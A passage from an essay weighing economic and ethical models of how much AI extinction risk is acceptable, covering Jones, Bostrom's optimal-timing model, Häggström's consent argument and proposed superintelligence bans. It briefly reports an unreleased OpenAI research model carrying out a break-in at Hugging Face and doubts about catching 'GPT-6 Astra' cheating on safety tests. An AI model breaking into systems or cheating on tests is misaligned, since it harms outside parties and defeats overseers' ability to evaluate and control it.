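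The case for accepting a large risk therefore rests mostly on medical benefits. Anyone using Jones's model to defend a 25% risk must show that AI would roughly double lifespans. Evidence that AI would make people much richer supports a risk of only a few percent if γ is 2 or more. Even a few percent is far above the 1 in 1,000 per year that Britain's HSE tentatively suggested as a limit for a single large accident.

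The answer also varies between people, because a year of life is worth fewer years of consumption to poorer people. With γ = 2 and 10% growth, an average American should want to start the AI if the yearly risk is below about 1.7%. The limit is 4% for someone with half the average consumption and about 0.8% for someone with twice the average.

Jones's model leaves out the option of waiting for a safer AI, though the paper notes that waiting may be best while the risk can still fall. The paper also cites a 2023 model by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman in which society can do better by delaying a transformative technology if some of the harm is irreversible. Irreversible harm is a reason to deploy gradually, since doing so has option value. If people first use a technology in a few areas where mistakes do little harm, they may discover the danger while they can still withdraw.

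### Life-years gained and lost

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) is mainly about delay. The paper takes a "person-affecting" view, which counts only the interests of people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, so a world without superintelligence is also dangerous for them. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

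In the simplest version, people either launch superintelligence now or never do. The average person alive has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, whose yearly chance of dying is about 0.07%. Life expectancy would then be 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

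(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40, so x < 97%

This break-even point depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the condition would be (1 − x) · 60 > 40, and developing it would raise life expectancy only if the risk were below about 33%.

### How long to wait

Safety research can lower the risk of a launch, but people keep dying while they wait for it. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40, or 2.5%) and m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The chance of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls at a rate r, so at time t it is p(t) = p₀e^(−rt). The expected number of remaining years is

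E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) · (1 − p(t))/m₁

The first term is the life people can expect before the launch. The second is the chance of still being alive at the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400 years. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and p* is 18.6%. People should then wait eight months if the risk starts at 20%, or 9.4 years if it starts at 50%. Either way, they launch with nearly a one-in-five chance that everyone dies. Another year of research would lower that chance by just under two percentage points, while 2.5% of the people now alive would die during the year.

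Bostrom then discounts the future, so that a year of life counts for less the later it comes. This adds a discount rate ρ to the denominator, which becomes m₀ + ρ + r. At 3% a year, p* falls to about 15%, and the eight-month wait becomes 2.6 years. Discounting has an even larger effect on the choice between launching now and never launching. The break-even risk drops from 97% to about 44%, because a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 discounted years, compared with 18 for one of 40 years.

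The next table gives Bostrom's optimal delays at the 3% discount rate. The columns show the risk if people launched today, and the rows show how much that risk falls each year because of research.

| Yearly cut in risk | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Now | Now | Now | Never | Never | Never | Never |
| 0.1% | Now | Now | Now | 142 years | 612 years | 784 years | 825 years |
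| 1% | Now | Now | Now | 29 years | 76 years | 93 years | 97 years |
| 10% | Now | Now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 17.4 years | 17.8 years |
| 50% | Now | 7.5 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | Now | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 99% | 1.7 months | 5.9 months | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

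If research reduces the risk quickly, a short wait gains most of the benefit of waiting. If research is very slow, waiting achieves little, so people should launch at once when the risk is moderate. When the risk is high, they should wait so long that, for nearly everyone now alive, it amounts to never launching. The best wait is about 10 to 20 years when the starting risk is high and research cuts it by around 10% a year.

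Two further adjustments have opposite effects on the best wait, which is 2.6 years in the case with a 20% risk and a 10% yearly cut. If life after a successful launch were twice as good as life today, people should launch at once. If they also disliked gambling with their lives, they should wait 1.1 years. Bostrom assumes a fairly mild dislike of gambling. Leaving discounting aside, someone with it would accept up to a 40% chance of dying immediately in return for doubling their remaining years. Bostrom bases this assumption on studies in health economics, but those studies did not cover preferences about living for 1,400 years.

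### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom expects safety research to be most productive just after the system is built. Before then, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Afterwards they can run the real system under restrictions, raise its abilities slowly while looking for failures, and build oversight for its actual weights. They can also use the system to help with the research. They will probably solve the easiest problems first, so progress should then slow.

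In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five more years, and 2% a year after that. A starting risk of 20% would fall to about 10.5% in the first 1.3 years. Over the next five years, it would fall only to about 8%, while nearly 12% of the people now alive would die. The best pause is therefore 1.3 years. It is the same length if the risk starts at 50%, but 6.3 years if it starts at 80% or more.

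Suppose an AI system would normally take five years to build, and safety research would cut its risk by 5% a year during that time. Those five years would reduce the risk by 23%, while the first 1.3 years after the system exists would reduce it by 48%. For starting risks of up to 50%, Bostrom finds that people should build the system immediately if they can, then pause for up to 1.3 years before full deployment.

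This is a strong theoretical argument for judging development more leniently than release, but it assumes that no catastrophe can happen before the launch. In the option-value formula, that means setting d, the risk of development, to zero, which is hard to accept after the Hugging Face breach. With a starting risk of 20%, the year-long second part of the pause would stop being worthwhile if the unreleased system had more than about a 1.5% chance of causing the catastrophe from inside the laboratory during that year. Bostrom considers one related case, in which very capable systems double the yearly death rate before the launch. The best pause at a 20% starting risk then shrinks from 1.3 years to less than seven months.

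Bostrom also adds safety tests, so the launch date depends on the results. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk, so one with a 20% chance of causing extinction passes four tests out of five. Even such weak tests help in every scenario, though not always by making the launch safer. In one scenario, they bring the average launch forward by about two years and raise the average risk at launch from 15.4% to 16.9%, because people stop waiting when a system keeps passing. Bostrom warns that testing is valuable only if decision-makers act on the results. The model also assumes that a system can't cheat, whereas OpenAI doubted it could reliably catch GPT-6 Astra cheating.

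### How a pause can do harm

Bostrom does not treat these results as a recommendation, partly because real pauses may go badly. If a pause comes too early, it may seem pointless, and people may then refuse another when it would help. Development may continue in secret or in less careful countries. If a government exempts national security, the work may move to the military, where outsiders have less oversight. Chips and algorithms may keep improving while large training runs are on hold, making progress sudden and more dangerous when the pause ends. A temporary pause might also become permanent, or require a system of control that makes governments more oppressive.

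Bostrom worries least about a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer but carries more of the dangers above. Rules that allow a launch only once developers meet a safety standard might be better in theory, but Bostrom thinks the criteria could be difficult to write precisely enough.

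One reader who commented on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that many of these are examples of a pause failing, and that a successful pause would cover both hardware and algorithms. That is a fair reply to the argument about sudden progress, but it is less helpful in practice because outsiders can't easily tell when a developer has found a better algorithm. The reader also pointed out that governments already control nuclear material and some weapons without global totalitarianism, which is a reasonable answer to the fear of oppressive enforcement.

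### Who counts

The most common objection to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* was that it ignores future generations. In the online discussion of the paper, Jan Kulveit wrote that ordinary people want things the calculation leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that does not end. Oliver Habryka argued that the same reasoning would have led every earlier generation to gamble everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago as a result.

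Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may deserve some weight within a more complicated view, and that philosophers should therefore work out what it implies. He answered Kulveit that caring about one's children is a reason to wait, but caring about one's elderly parents is a reason to hurry. He also argued that governments act more as if they wanted to benefit current citizens than as if everyone who might ever live counted equally. Habryka accepted that people care less about future generations, but said this was very different from being indifferent to extinction.

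Another reader doubted that people care much about distant generations, since they rarely act on that concern, but even weak concern can change the result. One commenter took Bostrom's undiscounted model and supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait then grows from eight months to 11 years. People would still expect to live 1,008 years instead of 1,120, and the chance of extinction at launch would fall from nearly 19% to about 6%. Habryka's objection is therefore serious, because the case for launching within months depends on giving future people almost no weight.

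If only humanity's survival matters, the wait can be longer still. Bostrom summarises a 2021 model by D. Binder that weighs the one-time risk of launching superintelligence against the background risk that something else destroys humanity first. In such a model, people should keep waiting as long as another year would reduce the launch risk by more than the background risk it adds. If the background risk were 0.1% a year, and the launch risk again started at 20% and fell by 10% a year, the best wait would be about 29 years. At a background risk of 1% a year, it would be about eight years.

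Jones's model has faced a similar complaint. A reader commenting on *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wrote that the model "massively overvalues options that risk extinction" because it leaves out the true arguments against extinction. But Jones does count future generations, and finds that giving them more weight can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI brings infinite wealth but no longer lives, the acceptable risk with γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1% when later years count for more, and it approaches zero as discounting disappears. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change in weight raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too.

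The 91% figure is a misleading guide to when to launch. It comes from comparing adopting AI now with never adopting it, but a society that cares so much about the distant future would lose little by waiting. If ten years of research could cut the risk from 90% to 10%, that society should wait, since future generations could still have the longer lives. Counting future people therefore favours waiting whenever research can make the launch much safer and the background risk is low.

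People alive today would not agree on a launch date either. Those who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. Bostrom notes that a policy that gave extra weight to the worst off would therefore favour launching sooner. A person who thinks 70 years is already a full life would prefer to wait longer. Whatever the date, some people would face a gamble they would have refused, which raises the question of consent.

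### How large the benefits are, and who gets them

In both models an average person gets the benefits, but in reality some people might not. If superintelligence gave 3,000 people another 1,360 years and everyone else nothing, average life expectancy would rise by about four and a half hours, and the break-even risk in Bostrom's simplest model would be about 1 in 78,000. The break-even risk falls that low only when almost everyone is excluded. If a tenth of humanity had the full 1,400-year life expectancy, it would still be 77%. The other nine-tenths would bear the risk and gain nothing, which shows that the model largely leaves out fairness.

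A successful launch might also be bad for most people. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that an AI might serve a few powerful people who permanently dominate everyone else. Neither model includes outcomes worse than death, and even a small chance of such an outcome lasting for centuries could matter a great deal.

Medicine might also advance without superintelligence. If people expected other treatments to extend their lives, they could wait longer for superintelligence. Bostrom models this, but a reader complained that he never estimates how likely it is. Bostrom replied that progress on ageing has been slow. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed up that progress, which he sees as another reason to pause late rather than early. Much of the promised benefit might then arrive without the largest risk.

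Both models also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, because each person faces the same chance of dying. Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree. A critic of Bostrom pointed out that, by the same arithmetic, killing 97% of humanity would be worthwhile if the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom answered that the simple model is meant to show only that a launch would raise average life expectancy at any risk below 97%, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that killing people at random may be morally different from letting technology progress, even if the numbers are the same. This is a sensible reply, but in making it Bostrom concedes that a gain in life expectancy is not enough to justify a risk.

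### Whether speed changes the risk

Jones sets the growth rate and the yearly risk separately, but warns that the AI most able to raise living standards is also the most likely to be dangerous. Suppose an AI that doubled growth to 20% also tripled the yearly risk to 3%. With γ = 2, the total risk worth accepting would fall from 4% to about 1.4%.

In Bostrom's model, the only downside of hurrying is losing the safety research that people would have done in the time they skip. But a hurried developer might also cut corners or push rivals into doing the same. With a starting risk of 20%, the five-year project described above, and a 1.3-year pause after either route, a person alive today has about an 87% chance of living to see a successful launch if developers hurry, and 79% if they take the full five years. The slower route becomes better if hurrying raises the starting risk to more than about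 36%. The advice to be swift therefore depends on how much hurrying would raise the risk, which nobody knows.

### Whether anyone could stop

Both models also assume that somebody can choose. Jones sets aside the question of how society would shut the AI down. Bostrom acknowledges that his paper treats the launch date as something the world can set, although nobody has full control over it. The final table shows why this assumption matters. For the same project with a starting risk of 50%, it gives the chance that a person alive today will live to see a successful launch.

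| | No pause | Three-month pause | 1.3-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the system at once | 50% | 63% | 72% |
| Take five years to build it | 54% | 63% | 68% |

Hurrying is better than the alternative if developers then pause for 1.3 years, about equal if they pause for three months, and worse if they don't pause at all. Bostrom writes that the leading company is only a few months ahead, and a pause that relies on such a lead can't last much longer than the lead itself. OpenAI's pause over Astra lasted only weeks, and Anthropic no longer promises to delay when a less careful rival is close behind. At this level of risk, a developer who can't count on a pause of more than three months should not use Bostrom's model as a reason to hurry.

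## Imposing a risk of catastrophe on people who have not agreed to it

Jones and Bostrom ask how large a gamble on advanced AI would be good for an average person. Even a gamble that is good for the average person can be wrong to take on behalf of people who never agreed to it. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström argues that the leading AI companies are taking such a gamble with everyone's lives.

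### The taxi and the bridge

Häggström imagines a family in a taxi approaching a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who in August 2025 was deciding whether to release GPT-5. But nobody knew the probability of disaster from the release, eight billion lives were at stake instead of four, and almost nobody had a chance to refuse because Altman hadn't asked for their permission. Häggström thinks all of these differences strengthen Altman's duty to hold back.

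A useful AI model also offers far more than five minutes, so the difference in stakes is less one-sided than that. Häggström accepts this but thinks the possible harm is still many orders of magnitude greater than the benefit. His argument is convincing when the benefit is a better chatbot, but less so when it is the cure for ageing that Bostrom has in mind.

Häggström would not be troubled by a 10⁻³⁰ chance of GPT-5 ending civilisation, because crossing a street probably has a greater chance of setting off a global catastrophe. A one-in-a-million chance is harder to dismiss, since it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths among eight billion people. He takes that figure seriously but won't call the risk forbidden on that basis alone, because philosophers still dispute whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. Using Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ future people would raise the figure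 to 10 billion, but Häggström considers this unnecessary when people alive today are in danger.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction from AI that a person would accept. His own is 2%, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström gives no number, but says his limit is far below the current risk, which he puts well into double digits. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they deploy a model.

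He also warns against applying such a limit to each model separately, since 35 releases with an independent 2% risk each would more likely than not cause extinction. The same point weakens his case against GPT-5, because his double-digit estimate appears to describe continued AI development as a whole and so doesn't show how much risk that one release added.

OpenAI released GPT-5 that month (Platformer, *My dinner with Altman*) and no catastrophe followed, but that doesn't settle whether the decision was right. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) describes an engineer who leaves a bridge unreinforced despite a 50% chance that it will collapse under a heavy load. Even if the bridge holds, most people would say she acted wrongly.

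Häggström's objection covers building as well as release. Testers have to use a model to find out what it can do, and a model that is good at manipulating people might manipulate them. The developer can't rule this out beforehand, because it needs the tests to learn what the model can do. Häggström concludes that it is "morally impermissible" to keep building more powerful AI without meaningful guarantees that it won't one day kill everyone. Since he accepts some risk, "guarantees" presumably means strong evidence that the risk is below a limit, but he doesn't set the limit. In his view, the thought that someone else would build the technology anyway explains the companies' behaviour but doesn't excuse it.

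### Can a small risk violate someone's rights?

Hansson gives an example of why fewer expected deaths may not be enough to justify an action. Gas is leaking in a chemical factory, and the only repairman who can fix the leak would have a 90% chance of dying. The alternative is to release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending in the repairman causes 0.9 expected deaths instead of 10, but Hansson thinks a rational person might refuse to do it because it would be unfair to the repairman and infringe his rights. An extinction risk doesn't single anyone out in this way, although a cyberattack on one hospital would.

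A simple way to protect people like the repairman is to give everyone a right not to be exposed to risk. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) asks how small a chance of harm would violate such a right. One answer is to multiply the size of the harm by its probability and set a threshold for the result. Nozick doubts that a defender of natural rights can do this in a principled way. On a natural-rights view, stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights, so there is no minimum for harms that are sure to happen from which to derive a threshold for harms that might happen.

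A right against being exposed to any risk of harm, however small, would forbid almost everything. Driving through a town might kill a pedestrian. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* gives the example of making toast, which has perhaps a one-in-billions chance of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two solutions. One is that only risks above a threshold violate rights, and the other is that rights are not absolute.

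Thomson (1990), in *The Realm of Rights*, finds the threshold hard to set. Someone who throws a log onto a road exposes a passer-by to a bruise, a broken arm or a broken neck, so there is no single harm whose probability one could measure. Thomson also considers a person who secretly plays Russian roulette on a man, Smith. The gun doesn't fire and Smith never finds out, so he isn't harmed. Thomson says the act was wrong because it imposed a high risk without justification. She can say this without claiming that it infringed any right of Smith's, and she accepts that there may sometimes be good reason to impose even a high risk.

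On this view, a benefit can help justify building or releasing a dangerous model. But Thomson does think people have a right not to be harmed, and that someone can infringe it without being at fault. If a model killed people in a way nobody could have foreseen, its developer would have infringed their rights, whether the model was still in training or already on sale. The developer could still have infringed their rights if a terrorist had misused the model to kill them, because Thomson thinks one person can cause a harm through another person's free choice.

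Nozick considers three ways to treat a risky act: ban it, allow it if the risk-taker compensates anyone harmed, or allow it if the risk-taker pays everyone exposed. OpenAI could compensate Hugging Face for a break-in, but nobody would be left to compensate after an extinction. Nozick suggests that if money can't make up for death, the next best policy may be to pay everyone exposed. Suppose people would accept $10 each for a one-in-a-million chance of dying. Paying eight billion people would cost $80 billion, which a large AI company might manage. At the same rate, a 1% risk would cost $100,000 per person, or $800 trillion in total, several times what the world produces in a year.

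On Nozick's principle, the public wouldn't have to compensate developers for banning them from training frontier models. Nozick thinks society may owe compensation to someone with epilepsy whom it forbids to drive, because driving is an ordinary and important part of life. But neighbours owe nothing to a manufacturer whom they stop from using an unusually dangerous process, and training a frontier model is more like that process than like driving.

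### A fair share of the benefits

Hansson treats the right not to be put at risk as one that good reasons can override, and asks which reasons are good enough. He rejects a rule that only compares total benefits with total risks, because it allows some people to benefit by endangering others. Requiring each risky act to benefit everyone it endangers would be too strict, since a stranger's car journey does nothing for the pedestrians it puts at risk. But those pedestrians may also drive, and so benefit from a system that allows everyone to drive.

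People also exchange different kinds of risk. Someone who lives near a factory may never buy its products, but may use goods from another factory that endangers someone else. Hansson would allow such a risk as long as it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of each person exposed. He requires the system to be equitable because otherwise a protected upper class could leave all the dangerous work to people who were only slightly better off than they would be outside society.

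Driving can meet that condition more easily than building a frontier model can. Hansson's later article, *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (2018), recommends identifying who is exposed to a risk, who benefits and who decides. During development, a company's leaders decide, and its investors and staff expect most of the early gains. Staff at least chose the job and receive a salary. Outsiders share the danger without having chosen it, and benefit only if the work leads to something they can use. For example, a break-in at Hugging Face was carried out mainly by a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

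OpenAI could answer that the relevant system is AI development as a whole, and that Hugging Face makes its money from it. Hansson allows indirect exchanges of this kind, but the condition becomes too easy to meet if developers can count every benefit of modern technology as compensation for the risks they create. A fairer test would count only the benefits that depend on taking the risk in question.

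Release spreads the benefits more widely, because customers can use the model and patients may get medicines it helped to discover. People who can't afford the model or the medicines would still face the same risk of extinction. Morgan-Knapp (2015), in *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, argues that those who would otherwise lose from a risky activity can demand protective standards and a share of its benefits. An AI company could meet part of this demand by supplying cheap medicines to poor countries.

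Hansson's condition therefore gives little reason to judge development more leniently than release. If a company builds a dangerous model and then responsibly shelves it, outsiders have borne the risk of development and received almost nothing in return, except perhaps some knowledge.

### Complaints before and after the outcome

Contractualism, a theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, holds that an act is right if it can be justified to everyone it affects. Contractualists compare people's complaints one by one instead of adding them up, so no number of headaches can outweigh one person's death. They disagree about how to treat risk. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains the dispute with an example from Johann Frick, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines.

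| Vaccine | What happens | Strongest complaint beforehand | Strongest complaint afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All survive, each with one paralysed leg | A paralysed leg | A paralysed leg |
| 2 | Each child has a 0.1% chance of dying | A 0.1% chance of death | Death |
| 3 | 1,000 identified children die | Certain death | Death |

Scanlon originally judged choices by the complaints people would have after the outcome, or "ex post". On that view, vaccine 1 is the right choice, because it is practically certain that at least one child will die with vaccine 2, and about 1,000 are expected to. Frick judges by each child's prospects beforehand, or "ex ante", and chooses vaccine 2. If a healthy life is worth 10 and a life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, vaccine 2 gives every child an expected value of 9.99. A doctor who cared only about one child would choose it, and Frick thinks the same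 reasoning holds for all one million children. Scanlon later changed his position, crediting Frick's work.

Frick's view might permit a surprisingly large risk from AI. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of killing everyone and a 20% chance of giving a sick patient ten more years. The patient gains two expected years. A healthy young person with 60 years left, who gains nothing from the model, loses 0.6 expected years. The patient has the stronger complaint, and because contractualists don't add complaints together, it would outweigh the complaints of billions of healthy people. The gamble would fail an ordinary calculation of total benefits, so a theory that protects individuals can give everyone less protection against a shared catastrophe than that calculation does.

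Extinction raises a different problem for the ex post view. Vaccine 2 is almost certain to kill someone, but a 1% risk of extinction leaves a 99% chance that nobody dies. If a possible death counts as much as a certain one, the view again rules out driving and making toast. If a possible death counts in proportion to its probability, the view becomes closer to Frick's. The ex post view is easier to apply to ordinary misuse. A model with 100 million users may be almost certain to contribute to somebody's death, while a laboratory accident may well never happen. The view therefore gives a stronger objection to release than to building, though the same objection applies to cars, which are certain to kill someone.

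Rüger criticises Frick with a case in which a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes. The villain will either shoot the one hostage whose box can't stop a bullet, or fire at the other 25, injuring them and lowering the value of each of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If everyone can see who is in the weak box, contractualists would save that person. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's life has an expected value of 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so Frick's view lets the person in the weak box die. Rüger sees no reason why hiding the victim's identity should matter. Applied to AI, Frick's view could let a company make a risk look more acceptable by not finding out who would suffer from it.

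*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes that contractualists should discount a complaint about a possible harm only by the objective chance that the harm won't happen, not because we don't know whether it will. This could make release harder to justify than training. Once a developer has trained a model, its parameters may already determine whether it would try to escape human control, and the developer's estimate of a 1% chance that it would may reflect only ignorance. But a developer that doesn't know whether the model would try to escape can't easily apply the rule. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, would count both the harm that occurs and the risk that people have to live under. On that view, people could complain about a dangerous model even if it never hurt them.

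People also differ in how much they dislike risk. Scharding (2021), in *Contractualism and risk preferences*, objects that some people could reasonably reject the limits contractualists propose. Aaronson's 2% limit has the same problem, because one person's acceptance of a limit doesn't make it acceptable to everyone else.

### Who could agree to it?

Häggström doubts that medicine's rule of informed consent can work for a whole society. If every person could refuse a large engineering project the way a patient can refuse an operation, one objector could stop it. He notes that Hansson would not call it informed consent if people couldn't refuse. Häggström asks instead for collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. The 2025 statement on superintelligence similarly makes strong public support a condition for lifting its proposed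 ban. Häggström thinks companies need such consent even if no catastrophe happens, because they expect their products to transform work and society.

An election would still leave some people exposed to a risk they had voted against, and American voters couldn't consent for people in India or Brazil. Hansson considers asking instead what people would hypothetically agree to, but finds no rule for taking risks that everyone would adopt.

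Customers who use a released model can accept the chance that it will give them bad advice or lose their data, but they can't accept on a neighbour's behalf the risk that another customer will use it to attack that neighbour. The neighbour can't avoid this risk by not using the model. User consent is therefore a reason to be more lenient about harms to users, but not about catastrophes.

Consent is even harder to obtain during development, because the public may not know that a model exists. Release at least lets people see what AI can do before they vote on the next step. But if training could cause a catastrophe, people would have to vote before it began, when nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do.

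Nobody can obtain consent from future people. Parents can accept a medical risk for a child, but they are supposed to act in that child's interest, and nobody has a similar role for all later generations. The benefits of a shared system don't fully solve the problem either. Nozick discusses the legal scholar Charles Fried's proposal that people might agree to impose normal risks on one another because everyone gains the same freedom. He objects that children who die from those risks never get to use that freedom. People who are never born because of an extinction would get no benefit either. Future people also can't consent to a long delay, which could leave them poorer or sicker, so the lack of their consent doesn't favour either development or delay.

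Opinion polls show what some people alive today want. Häggström cites a 2023 article in Vox about American opinion and a 2025 article in Time about British opinion, and infers that a "silent majority" in the West wants to slow the race towards superintelligence. He doesn't report what level of risk people would accept. Someone might favour a slowdown because they worry about unemployment, and still accept a small chance of catastrophe in return for a cure for cancer. To measure how much risk people would tolerate, a survey would have to state the probability, the benefit and what would happen if developers waited. It would also need separate questions about building and releasing a model, since people might accept research on a model that they wouldn't want on sale. Even a clear result would only be evidence of what people would agree to, and wouldn't mean that they had agreed.

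### Deaths from delay

Defenders of rapid development can reply that people who die while waiting for a cure haven't agreed to the delay. Suppose one passenger in Häggström's taxi is having a heart attack and will die unless the driver jumps the bridge to reach a hospital within minutes.

The daily deaths Bostrom counts add up to about 62 million a year, or nearly 0.8% of the world's population. If AI could immediately prevent all of those deaths, and every death counted equally, a year's delay would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk of extinction by at least about 0.8 percentage points. Real medicines would save far fewer people in their first year, so a smaller cut would be enough.

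That comparison treats killing people and failing to save them as equally bad. Thomson's example of a man at a light switch suggests they differ. Flipping the switch would burn his neighbour but also save five lives. She thinks he may flip it if the burn is very minor, but not if it would seriously and permanently disable the neighbour. A company that releases a lethal model causes deaths, while one that waits usually allows disease to continue. Someone who thinks causing a death is five times as bad as allowing one would accept a year's delay to cut the risk by about 0.16 percentage points.

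Delay can still be wrong, even if causing harm is worse than failing to help. Thomson also discusses a baby left on a doorstep, whom the person living there ought to help, although a stranger across the river has no such duty. A company that already has a safe and effective cure is like the person living there. A government that forbids the company to release the cure is stopping a rescue, which seems closer to causing harm than to failing to help. The government would need a good reason, such as strong evidence that the model behind the cure could cause a catastrophe and that the company can't supply the cure without releasing the model.

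Before a model exists, its medical benefits are only a hope, and no one is withholding a treatment from any particular patient. Deaths from delay are therefore a stronger objection to withholding a finished model than to not building one. A developer that cites those deaths as a reason to build a dangerous model would have to show that the cures are likely, that safer research couldn't produce them soon, and that patients would receive them.

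## Proposals to ban the development of superintelligence

Häggström concluded that nobody should keep building more powerful AI without strong evidence that it is safe. Three recent proposals would apply a similar rule to superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, released the first as a public statement in October 2025. In a book published that year, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) called for a worldwide halt, and their colleagues drafted an agreement to carry it out. In November 2026, OpenAI asked developers to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes. All three would allow superintelligence under some conditions, but these differ greatly.

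### What each proposal would forbid

The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The introduction describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The statement has more than 71,000 signatures. The signatories include five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and political figures from the left and right, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The statement does not specify who would decide whether scientists agree, or how much public support would be enough.

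Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. The book's website includes their illustrative treaty, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Four MIRI researchers then wrote a fuller version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds a limit of 10²³ operations for post-training.

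The coalition would also locate the world's AI chips and ban research that makes general AI more capable. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* instead proposes limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits would loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI", citing its uses in science, medicine and cyber defence. But they also write that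 OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

| Proposal | What it forbids | For how long | What would lift the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | No fixed term | Scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public support |
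| MIRI's agreement | Developing or deploying superintelligence, large training runs, and some AI research | Possibly decades | Possible conditions include proven alignment methods, controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project |
| OpenAI's essay | Passing a capability threshold without sufficient safeguards | Until the safeguards exist | Evidence that they are sufficient |

### Is any of them absolute?

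None of the three proposals is an unconditional ban. The *Statement on Superintelligence* includes conditions for lifting its ban. MIRI's researchers want to prevent the "premature" creation of superintelligence, and the preamble to the treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website limits the treaty's aim to preventing superintelligence "under present conditions". The book's argument is also about today's methods, so it would not rule out building superintelligence with much better ones.

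The proposals also differ in how they treat benefits. The *Statement on Superintelligence* does not list benefits among its conditions, so a promised cure for cancer could not substitute for scientific consensus, though it might win public support. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, but want world leaders to weigh risks and benefits when deciding how long a halt should last.

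OpenAI's remark that it would rather never build superintelligence is absolute in the sense that no benefit would justify surrendering human control. But the remark rules out an outcome, loss of control, whereas a developer has to decide whether to build a particular system. Any superintelligence would carry some chance of escaping control, so applying the rule requires a threshold for acceptable risk. OpenAI has not said whether it would accept a chance of 1%.

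Constantin notes that the essay also does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI proposes to measure progress partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, points out that OpenAI's scores come from tests on its own private code, so outsiders can't verify them. A limit set relative to human ability could also keep rising as AI tools make people more capable. Downes (2026), in the commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, says the proposal effectively means "there are no limits".

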